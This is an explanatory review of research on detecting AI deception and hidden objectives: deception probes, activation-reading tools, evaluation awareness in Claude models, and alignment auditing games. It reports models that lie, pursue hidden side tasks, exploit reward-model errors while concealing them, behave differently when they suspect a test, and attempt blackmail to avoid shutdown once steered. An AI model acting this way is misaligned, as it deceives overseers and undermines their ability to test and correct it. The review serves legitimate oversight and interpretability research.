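In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret agent who guards documents under the White House and knows about a possible breach. When the President asks whether everything is secure, Gemini 2.5 Pro says yes, which MASK would label dishonest. But it also describes its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel. When Smith and colleagues asked it who had probably written prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, so it may not have believed it was deceiving a real President.

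Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. The effect went away when they told Gemini to *pretend* to be Qwen. Gemini may have been sincere when it falsely claimed to be Qwen.

Other apparent lies are clumsy attempts to follow instructions. In an early version of one Liars' Bench test, a user asked a multiple-choice question, said that the right answer would help build a bioweapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately disrupting the user's plan. Because the model disclosed this, the wrong answer was probably not an attempt to fool the user.

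These doubts affect a large share of the labels. Cooney and colleagues used another model to check the labels in one Liars' Bench dataset, and its judgments differed from the labels for 34% of the answers marked as lies and 13% of those marked as honest. The checking model also makes mistakes, but spot checks by hand suggested that many of the questions had wrong answer keys. Hopkins and colleagues changed about 25% of their own labels after a stronger model reviewed them.

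Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. One is to label an answer as deceptive only when the model states an intent to deceive in its chain of thought. This is fairly safe for current models, but it can't show that a detector works on deception the model never writes down. Another is to train a model to lie, but the model may learn a reflex or come to believe the falsehood. A third is to study agents carrying out tasks, since their actions may contradict their words, but an agent's actions then have more possible explanations.

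Cooney and colleagues combined the first two approaches. They kept only lies where the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief, and checked that some of the models also acted on the belief in unrelated tasks. They admit that this is circular, because proving that a model lied is a form of lie detection, so the test can contain only lies that some method already catches.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors trained on simple lies will fail on strategic deception, not that they will fail. This matters less to an auditor looking for leads, who can work with a probe that detects general misbehaviour, whatever the model believed. But a developer who wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that a model does not believe it has a certain goal needs labels that are right about beliefs. Cooney and colleagues think the auditor's use is plausible and the developer's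 is far from achievable.

### Larger probes and more data

The best results so far come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They dealt with the labelling problem by training on falsehoods that are evident from the conversation itself, such as an assistant misreporting the result of a tool it has just used, so the labels depend much less on guesses about what the model believes. They collected 163,016 conversations of 28 types and estimated that fewer than 1% were mislabelled.

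Most of the examples end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The researchers included honest and deceptive answers, each followed by a true or a false reply to this question, so a probe can't succeed by learning that "yes" is usually a lie or that any conversation containing a lie is suspicious.

Their largest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange. On the model Qwen3.5-397B it has about 7 million parameters, compared with about 25,000 for a set of linear probes on the same layers. To check an answer, the researchers add a question about it, insert each possible reply in turn, and subtract:

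*contrast = score with the lying reply − score with the truthful reply*

Anything that raises both scores, such as a suspicious topic, cancels out.

The researchers tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, in which AI agents do a task for a user and some also pursue a hidden side task. The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on Qwen3.5-397B, and results were still improving when the training data ran out. However, the agents with a side task were instructed to pursue it, so the probe may partly be detecting the instruction. An agent that turned against its user for its own reasons would have no such instruction in its context.

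The probes also caught lies that nobody could identify from the conversation. In one test, two model organisms denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one of them was telling the truth. Their transcripts look alike without the written reasoning, but a probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995.

Seven of the eight model organisms in this group of tests came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had performed poorly on them. The AUROC was above 0.90 on five of the eight. This is an improvement, but a much simpler method did equally well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the largest probe. For the simpler method, the researchers asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie.

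How well a probe detects a lie can also depend on whom the model is talking to. One model organism secretly recommends a fictional cloud company, but only to business customers. A probe caught 94% of the model's denials of this to business customers, but only 2% of the same denials to users on the free tier. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may "believe" it has no hidden goal when it talks to free users. An auditor who tested the model only as a free user would probably have found nothing.

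### False alarms when deception is rare

Test sets usually contain about as many lies as honest answers, while in real use lies may be very rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of deceptive answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of honest ones, and that one answer in 10,000 is deceptive. For a million answers, the results would be:

| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 9,999 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 989,901 |

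Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct. An alarm is therefore not proof of deception, although it makes deception about 94 times more likely than before.

A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more deception. When Hollinsworth and colleagues cut the false-alarm rate of their best probe on Qwen3.5-397B from 5% to 1%, it caught 73% of the agents' steps from the start of the side task onward, down from 94%. Even if the probe in the example had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and still caught 95% of deceptive answers, less than 9% of its alarms would be correct.

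The alternative is a second check on the flagged answers. It can take a lot of time and resources per answer because it examines only about 1% of the traffic. Suppose it confirms 90% of the real cases and wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms. That leaves about 86 real cases and 100 false alarms, so 46% of the remaining alarms are right. Raising that share to 90% would require the second check to wrongly confirm no more than about one false alarm in 1,000.

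These error rates have to hold for the answers that the probe flagged, which are not typical. Many might be fiction, sarcasm or role-play, which could also mislead the second check. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20% of the probe's false alarms, about 2,000 would remain and only 4% of the remaining alarms would be right. So the second check needs to use evidence that the probe did not. Google DeepMind suggests an AI investigator that reruns the flagged case with details changed to see what drove the behaviour. This would cost too much to do for every answer, but less than having a person investigate.

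### Probes compared with transcript readers

A language model that reads the transcript could do the second check or replace the probe. In the July 2026 contest, the organisers' three probes had average AUROCs between 0.57 and 0.64. A fairly small model that read the transcripts averaged 0.76, doing very well on one dataset and little better than chance on the other.

EleutherAI greatly improved the transcript reader by splitting its job into three steps. The reader first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect model's answer, then rewrote the suspect's answer as a list of factual claims, and finally judged whether the answer was deceptive. This raised the average AUROC to 0.93, and adding white-box signals raised it only to 0.95.

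Some of this success may come from fact-checking. EleutherAI took trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always got right and others that it always got wrong, and paired each with the same reply, "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Nothing in the reply shows whether it is a lie, yet three transcript readers reached AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. The readers probably used their own knowledge to estimate which questions Gemma could answer, since language models learn from much of the same text. This would work less well if the suspect had much more knowledge than the reader, or if the lie was about the suspect's own goals.

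Text-based detectors can also learn to recognise which model wrote a text instead of whether the model is being deceptive. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found this in a detector meant to catch models underperforming on purpose (*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*). It caught 89% of cases when the test mixed text from different models, but only 2% when all the text came from the same model.

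On long agent tasks, the best probes now have an advantage over models that read the transcript without the agent's chain of thought. On Qwen3.5-397B, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the agents' steps than Kimi K3, a large open model, did by reading the transcript. The probe also cost far less to run. The gap was smaller on other agents, and when Kimi K3 was the agent, GPT-6.1 Sol matched the best probe by reading the transcript. In Cooney and colleagues' tests, a model that could also read the chain of thought had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained-in lies, well above any probe, but the researchers had selected those lies because the reasoning revealed them.

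Denamganaï proves that when the transcript is enough to determine the truth, the activations contain no more information about it than the transcript does, so a probe cannot beat a perfect transcript reader. In practice a probe can still be better, because real readers miss things and are expensive to run. In other cases the transcript is not enough. When Denamganaï put hints into multiple-choice questions, the transcript could not show whether the hint had caused the model's answer, but a linear probe could detect this from the activations.

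Similarly, EleutherAI's final system had a transcript reader judge every answer and used its one linear probe only when the transcript included tool use and the reader had found no factual claim to check.

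## Reading thoughts a model does not write down

A deception probe tests for one property, and its builders have to choose that property and collect labelled examples in advance. Researchers often want to know more broadly what a model represented at a given point but did not write down. Several newer tools help with this by turning activations into words.

The main use so far is detecting evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer who is about to shut it down, after it learns that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 decided not to, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description decoded from its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If the description is accurate, the refusal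 is weaker evidence of how the model would treat a real engineer.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

The description came from a natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026). An NLA has two language models. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers instead judge a description by how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

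The verbaliser has the same design as the model under study. Its prompt asks it to describe an activation, and at one position the researchers replace the usual token vector with the activation *h*, scaled by a constant. The verbaliser then writes a description *z* of four or five short passages. The reconstructor is a shortened version of the same design that stops at the layer *h* came from. It reads *z*, and a final linear step converts its own activation at the last token into a guess, *ĥ*. The loss is the squared distance between the guess and the original, averaged over many activations:

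*L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²*

To make this number easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the loss from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*. The result is the fraction of variance explained:

*FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)*

Guessing the average every time scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

A plain copy of the model wrote nonsense when used as the verbaliser, because it had not been trained to read a middle-layer activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore gave the verbaliser and the reconstructor a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and saved the activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 read each shortened text and listed the features that a language model would probably use to predict what came next. The verbaliser learned to produce these lists from the activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.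 The warm start usually gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. It also built Opus 4.5's guesses about how language models work into the descriptions, a bias that the researchers acknowledge but did not study carefully.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbaliser writes a description of each activation (several, in the versions for open models), and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from it. The verbaliser gets a higher reward when the error is smaller, and a penalty limits how far it drifts from its earlier way of writing. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions by ordinary regression. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71. The NLAs in the paper reached FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8.

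The loss does not require a description to be true, or even readable, so an FVE of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of the statements in a description are true. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalisers began producing garbled text while the FVE kept rising, presumably because the reconstructor had learned to decode it. To test whether the finished NLAs used a private code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

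The loss also barely penalises the verbaliser for omitting a concept that makes up a small part of an activation, because the omission has little effect on the reconstruction. A suspicion of being tested could be such a concept, so its absence from a description is only weak evidence that the model had no such suspicion.

Its presence is better evidence, though descriptions often contain false details, so researchers look for themes that recur across several tokens. They can also test a description by editing it. In one experiment, the system prompt for Opus 4.6 contained a reward function that paid for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. The model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The NLA's descriptions did mention it, along with a suspicion that this was an alignment evaluation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty"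 in the description of a single token and built a steering vector from the two versions:

*v = reconstruction from the edited description − reconstruction from the original*

Adding *v* at that token made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. The edit only reversed the description's account of the reward, so the result suggests that the NLA had found something that influenced the model's choice. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

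### Activation oracles

Researchers can't choose what an NLA describes, but they can ask an activation oracle a question, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?", and it answers from the activations.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built one by fine-tuning a language model on prompts that contain a layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question. After the oracle's second layer, they add an activation *v* from the model under study to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder, scaled to the same length:

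*h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖*

The training questions need known answers. Some are about the instructions in a system prompt, such as what tone the assistant should take. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive. In a third kind, the oracle must predict the words just before or after the activations, and any text can be used to make unlimited examples. Training on about a million examples took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B, which is little compute by the standards of the field.

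The oracle could then answer questions quite unlike these. Karvonen and colleagues tested it on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On a version of Llama-3.3-70B that follows coded instructions and keeps them secret, the scores were closer, at 59% and 52%. In the strongest black-box method, the researchers began a sentence such as "The secret is" in the user's turn and let the model finish it. The oracle did at least as well as black-box methods on two of the three kinds of secret and worse on the third.

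The question can also suggest an answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may say yes because that is a plausible reply. When an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian, an NLA's descriptions had mentioned Russian well before the reply, although nobody had asked about it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to such unprompted evidence, and doubt that anyone would have thought to ask the right question. When they trained their own oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by as much as 10%. Their training recipe was minimal, so a better oracle might be less sensitive to wording.

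### The J-lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, turns an activation into a list of words without using a second language model. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It improves on the logit lens by accounting for how the remaining layers would change the activation.

The researchers measure how a small change to the activation at layer *ℓ* and position *t* would change the final-layer activation at that position and every later one, *t′*. They average the answer over positions and a thousand texts:

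*J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t*

This gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by the matrix and apply the usual unembedding *W_U*:

*word scores = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)*

The highest-scoring words are those that the activation tends to make the model output, immediately or later. Averaging over many texts identifies words that the activation generally makes more likely, even if the model doesn't use them in the current text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the part of the blackmail test about the affair, the highest-scoring words included "leverage" and "scandal". At the part about the shutdown, they included "threat" and "survival". "Fake" and "fictional" were among them early in the prompt, before the model had written anything.

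The J-lens mostly finds concepts that correspond to a single token, and the word lists it produces are unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Readable lists can also be hard to interpret. For example, "fictional" might appear because the model suspects a test or because the conversation is about novels.

| | NLA | Activation oracle | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher supplies | An activation | One or more activations and a question | An activation |
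| Output | A few short passages | An answer | A ranked list of tokens |
| Preparation | Train two language models together | Fine-tune one language model | Average over about a thousand texts |
| Main weakness | Slow, and often wrong about details | The question can suggest the answer | Misses concepts that have no token of their own |

The J-lens researchers compared the J-lens with NLAs by having an AI investigator use each tool to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 represented in six transcripts. On four of the transcripts, the investigator did about as well with the J-lens as with the NLA. On the Russian transcript, it scored 6.0 out of 10 with the J-lens and 9.9 with the NLA, because the J-lens listed no Russian-related words for the early tokens. On the odd-number transcript, it scored 4.5 with the J-lens and 10.0 with the NLA. But the answer key came from the earlier NLA study, so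 the comparison favours NLAs, and mistakes in that study could partly explain the low J-lens scores.

### Measuring evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to estimate how often Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical. Instead, they picked 50 tokens at random from Opus 4.6's responses in each transcript, leaving out tool calls, and had the NLA describe the activation at each. A language model then judged whether each description showed awareness of an evaluation, and the transcript counted as aware if at least one did. A separate judge looked for awareness in what Opus 4.6 had written.

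The descriptions were hard to judge because many test questions look like tests. The judge had to accept "this is a safety evaluation context" but reject a description that only identified the format of an Indian chemistry exam. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%. Some accepted descriptions are still debatable. One, for a science question, read "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question", which names a well-known benchmark, but the model may have recognised the style without concluding that someone was testing it.

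To measure how often the method finds awareness when there is no test, the researchers also ran it on 50 real coding sessions by Anthropic staff. It flagged two (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated 4% as an approximate noise floor and looked for evaluations that scored above 5%.

Ten of the 16 evaluations did, and in seven of those ten the model never stated any awareness. Stated awareness was above 5% only on the blackmail test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that the method found awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations with Claude.

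The noise floor is uncertain because it comes from only 50 coding sessions. Two were flagged, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that scored 6% could easily be no different from ordinary coding work. The 26% on SWE-bench Verified is much harder to explain as noise.

### Checking the measurement

Nobody can observe what a model believes, so the researchers could not compare these rates with a correct answer. Instead, they changed conditions that should affect the model's suspicion and checked whether the score moved in the expected direction.

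The researchers first tried steering, using a vector built from two matching prompts, one ordinary and one saying that the model was being tested. On all six evaluations, adding the vector at every layer raised the NLA score and subtracting it lowered the score. This happened even on general-knowledge and science questions where the model never mentioned a test. The result is reassuring, but the test is fairly easy, since a tool that describes activations should detect a concept that researchers have just added to them.

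Changing the prompts is a better check because it does not intervene on the activations. The researchers had Claude rewrite the user prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, one multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to identify it. On all 11 evaluations, the score for the rewritten prompts was the same as or lower than for the originals, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

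The J-lens gave similar results. Researchers scored each position by how strongly the lens favoured the words "fictional" and "simulation" over a hundred unrelated words. This score rose and fell with steering, and it dropped on all 11 sets of rewritten prompts, with eight of the drops statistically significant. The researchers also compared the two tools at the start of each model turn in a large set of audit transcripts, about 94,000 positions. The NLA method had flagged 198 of these, and the J-lens score separated them from the rest with an AUROC of 0.853. Because the tools work differently, their agreement makes it less likely that the awareness reported by the NLA is an artefact of the method, though the same activations could cause errors in both.

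In the blackmail test, the NLA method detected awareness of being tested less often than Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected a test. Sampling explains part of this gap. The responses ran to thousands of tokens and only a few expressed the suspicion, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss them. But the NLA descriptions of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not mention it either. Since the method missed awareness that was written in the transcript, it has probably also missed some that was never written down.

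The score also depends on how many tokens the researchers sample. Suppose every description in a transcript has the same independent chance *p* of showing awareness. Then the chance that at least one of 50 does is

*1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰*

If *p* is 0.6%, this gives the 26% measured on SWE-bench Verified. With the same *p*, sampling 10 tokens would give 6% and sampling 500 would give 95%. With 500 tokens, the noise floor would also rise from 4% to about 34%. Real descriptions are not independent, but the calculation shows that the score depends on how many tokens are sampled. The 26% is therefore not the probability that the model assigns to being in a test, or the share of problems that it recognizes as tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the score only to compare evaluations or conditions measured in the same way.

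Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation takes much less compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this might work, but prefer NLAs for two reasons. The question prompts the model to look back over the whole transcript, so it might connect clues that it had not connected at the time. A deceptive model could also lie. The verbaliser sees only one activation and is rewarded for describing it fully, so it has less opportunity to add new inferences and less reason to conceal anything. But it is still a capable language model and could infer more than the activation contains.

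### Steering the awareness down

A model that suspects it is being tested might refuse to blackmail Kyle because it thinks he is fictional, because it thinks blackmail is wrong, or for both reasons. Researchers can test which reasons apply by suppressing that suspicion and rerunning the scenario.

The J-lens researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They collected words from the lists that clearly indicated an artificial situation, such as "fake", "fictional", "scenario" and "simulation". They then deleted each word's direction from the activations at every token, across a range of layers. They ran six versions of the blackmail test 30 times each, with and without the deletion.

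| | Normal model | Awareness directions deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that this is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 (7%) |

The normal model would be very unlikely to make no attempts in 180 runs if its true rate were also 7%, so the deletion made a difference. In the runs that ended in blackmail, the model treated the shutdown as real and concluded it had no other option. In most other runs it still refused, often reasoning that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation. The model's good behaviour therefore depended partly, but not mainly, on recognising the test.

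The deletion could also have changed the behaviour in other ways. Removing the direction for "fictional" makes the model less likely to write that word, and a model that has written "this is clearly a test" will probably act on it. The change in behaviour may therefore come more from suppressing the statement than from suppressing the suspicion. The directions may also have legitimate uses. When Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results, the J-lens list was full of words like "fake" and "fraud", and the model ignored the results. Without these directions, a model might be worse at noticing attempts to manipulate it, both in tests and in real use. In that case, its behaviour after the deletion would be worse than the unmodified model's behaviour outside tests.

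The method is easier to judge on a model whose behaviour outside tests is already known. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (Hua et al., 2025) trained a model to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) when it believed it was being evaluated, and to leave them out otherwise. Steering against evaluation awareness made the model write code as it did in deployment, even when the prompt contained a cue it had learned to associate with tests. The steering vector came from the model as it was before this training, so the method did not rely on knowing what the training had added. However, type hints are harmless, and the researchers had planted the difference in behaviour. A model that had learned to hide a serious objective during tests might have a different internal representation of the belief that it is being tested.

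Other behaviours may respond differently from blackmail. Anthropic also used steering to suppress evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the Mythos series. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of that model's safety documentation, reports that the steered model was more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful system prompts. Steering had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation. Even with steering, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without it.

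The summary reports awareness in about 29% of Mythos Preview's audit transcripts and suggests that the model's behaviour in the other 71% is a more reliable guide. But the method missed cases of awareness on the blackmail test, so it may have missed some in that 71% too.

### Awareness in Claude Mythos 5.2

Evaluation awareness seems to be increasing with newer models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the figures in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an AI investigator with interpretability tools review each audit transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the investigator found signs of awareness inside the model and connected them to a particular choice the model made.

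| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures can't be compared with the Opus 4.6 rates, which came from 50 random tokens and did not require a connection to a choice. They are also much lower than the 96% in the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). That figure counts every case in which the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, whether or not this affected a choice.

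Anthropic does not train Claude to ignore signs of a test. Under its published principles, Claude may point out a suspected test but should behave the same way whether or not it thinks it is being tested. By that standard, the 43% figure is worrying if the model would have made worse choices had it not suspected a test, but much less worrying if it merely became more cautious about a strange request.

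The documentation is little help in deciding between these because, as cheema points out, it includes almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic could estimate both by repeating the audits with awareness steered down, as it did for Mythos Preview, and comparing the results with a control that deletes unrelated directions.

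## Auditing a model for hidden objectives

An alignment audit is a systematic investigation of whether a model has hidden or unwanted objectives or behaviours. Ordinary safety tests check what a model does, while an audit also examines why, since a model can do the right thing for the wrong reason. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues) compares such a model to a corporate spy who does good work while secretly pursuing power and influence.

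"Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives" defines objectives by behaviour. A model has an objective if its actions are consistent with pursuing it in a wide variety of settings, including ones it didn't encounter in training. The objective is hidden if the model generally doesn't disclose it when asked. This definition doesn't require the model to represent the objective internally, but white-box methods can only find an objective that leaves some trace in the activations or weights.

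### The steps of an audit

Suppose a chatbot puts chocolate in a sushi recipe and, when a user asks why, answers that it adds depth of flavour. An auditor who doubts this answer would work through roughly six steps, often going back to an earlier one.

Whoever plans an audit has to decide what the auditors can access, because access limits what they can conclude. A developer's own auditors can examine the weights and the training data. Outside auditors can generally only send the model prompts and read its answers, as Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) note in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. If a model writes strange recipes, for example, auditors without the training data can't rule out that someone simply trained it on such recipes.

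To generate hypotheses, the auditors talk to the model about many subjects and write down anything odd. They can also ask it to rate its own character, or have AI agents hold hundreds of conversations with it. A single oddity has many possible explanations, and finding more oddities helps rule some out. For example, a preference for chocolate could explain why a model keeps mentioning it, but not why the model also breaks Python's naming conventions and avoids telling people to see a doctor.

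Auditors can use several methods to elicit information that a model withholds. In prefilling, they write the first words of the model's answer and let it continue. In user persona sampling, they have the model write the user's next message. They can also give the model plain text to complete, without the chat format. The last two methods may work because developers train models to keep secrets mostly in the assistant role.

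The auditors look at which SAE features are active when the model writes "chocolate", or have an NLA describe the model's activations at that point. Either method gives them a lead, which may be wrong.

To confirm what is causing a behaviour, auditors change the suspected cause and check whether the behaviour changes with it. For example, if they think the model does whatever it expects a grader to reward, they can tell it about a new preference that graders supposedly have and see whether it complies.

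In their report, the auditors state the cause, the behaviours that follow from it, the evidence and their confidence. They should also say which kinds of flaw their methods would probably have missed.

### The 2025 auditing game

Auditors rarely learn whether they were right about a real model, so Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game. One group of researchers planted an objective in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and four teams tried to find it.

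The objective concerned reward models, which developers often use to train chatbots. A reward model imitates human judgements and scores the chatbot's answers. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They had a language model write documents that presented these errors as established facts. The documents included a food blogger's article, research abstracts and company memos, and many cited a fictional Oxford study.

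After training on these documents, Haiku had learned about the errors but exploited them no more than before. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52, first with example answers and then with reinforcement learning, and held out the other five as a test. Haiku began to exploit those five as well, though it had only read about them. This would be expected if its objective were to please reward models, but not if it had only learned 47 separate habits.

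In a further test, the model received several news articles and a question about one of them, on solar panels. Another article reported that reward models had an unexplained preference for code blocks, and the model sometimes put part of its answer about solar panels in a code block. It adopted such preferences more often when the article attributed them to reward models than to, say, mathematicians. Models that went through the same training without the documents showed much less of this behaviour.

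At first the model sometimes admitted why it behaved this way. To discourage this, the researchers included among the 52 errors a supposed tendency of reward models to punish such admissions. They also trained the model to resist prompts designed to extract the secret.

Three teams received the weights and a large sample of the training data. The sample included 4.5 million pretraining texts, of which about 450 (0.01%) were planted. A fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only query the model. The teams had about a day for open investigation. The researchers then planned to show them one oddity, the model's habit of ending poems with verses about the poem itself, and give them about two more days to explain it. To win, a team had to trace the habit to known reward-model errors and list more than 90% of those errors.

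| Team | Access | Route to the planted documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature for reward-model errors | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | Odd behaviours and prefilling, then an SAE feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Prefilling and searches of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | Never found them | More than 70 |

A single researcher found Team 1's solution by giving the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looking through the SAE features active at the full stop. The researcher checked almost 200 features before finding one whose most strongly activating training texts were planted documents. The researcher would have found this feature much sooner by looking at the word "behaviors" instead.

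Team 2 noticed a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for instance to recommend a film. Similar features led the team to 44 training examples that still contained a hidden scratchpad's label, which the developers had meant to remove. The team used this label to prefill answers and found more odd behaviours. When it then listed the behaviours in a prompt, the eighth most active feature was about reward-model errors.

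Team 3 collected hundreds of answers with openings such as "As I plan my response, I should remember not to mention". Some went on to mention reward models, and others an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for these terms when a different search succeeded. It had noticed the name Carlos Mendoza in a training example and looked it up in the other data, where the name appeared in a planted document. This search depended on an accident of the experiment, because the model that wrote the documents often used that name, but searching for the terms from the answers would have worked too.

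Team 4 identified less than 15% of the behaviours. Some of its findings were close to the answer. For example, the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. But too many explanations remained possible, including that someone had trained each oddity into the model separately. The other teams could rule this out by checking the data.

### What the SAEs and the training data added

Access to the training data made the biggest difference, since every team that succeeded did so by finding the planted documents. They could then read about the errors or ask the model to list them.

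Team 1's SAE may only have matched one text about misbehaving AI with another, although the result first looked like proof that SAEs could reveal information a model contains but does not output. Marks and colleagues later tried a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. They used the same sentence about concerning behaviours as the query, and a small open model unconnected to Haiku. A planted document ranked 20th.

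SAEs had a clearer advantage when the auditor started from the behaviour itself. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a shorter account of the research, gives the example of an omelette recipe with chocolate in it. A semantic search with this recipe returns other recipes, but the SAE features active while the model writes it include some for reward-model errors. Marks and colleagues also found 83 features that were active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in more than 90% of ordinary conversations. Two of these concerned reward-model errors, but the researchers thought to look there only after noticing one such feature.

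According to the same account, turning these features on and off showed that they caused the chocolate to appear. For some behaviours, however, strengthening the feature made the behaviour less likely, and the researchers could not explain why. They got useful rankings by using large interventions and ignoring the direction of the effect. This is good evidence that the features are involved in the behaviour, but it doesn't establish their role.

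Black-box methods also revealed a lot. When answers were prefilled with Team 3's opening, 11% mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them, although the researchers had trained the model to resist prefilling. When the model wrote both sides of a conversation, the user's side revealed information about the errors in 1.2% of transcripts and the assistant's side in 0.2%. Plain text completion did so in 11.4% of samples. But the model also mentioned the errors in 2.4% of texts it wrote from an empty prompt, which suggests that the documents had affected the model unusually strongly.

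The hours in the table can't be used to rank the methods, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and experience. The game was also easier than a real audit in one important way, because a few hundred documents stated exactly what was wrong with the model.

### Automated auditors

A person can play a particular auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. AI agents can start each run with no memory of earlier ones, so researchers can run them repeatedly with and without a tool and compare the results. Agents can also help audit the growing number of models that need it.

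In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three such agents. An investigator with chat, data search and interpretability tools won the game of Marks and colleagues in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If the runs were independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds would be

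*1 − (1 − 0.13)ⁿ*

which already reaches 43% with four runs. Pooling many runs should then have done better than 42%, so the runs probably tended to fail in the same way, or the system had trouble recognising a correct finding among wrong ones.

A second agent wrote tests for behaviours that researchers specified. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent held hundreds of conversations at once to look for anything concerning, and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. People still had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced. Anthropic had used the hidden-objective game while developing the investigator, which may therefore do worse on other models.

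These investigators still relied on the planted documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents succeeded with an SAE trained on data that included the documents and failed with one trained on data without them. An auditor of a real model may have no such documents to find, because the objective could have emerged from many training examples that never mention it.

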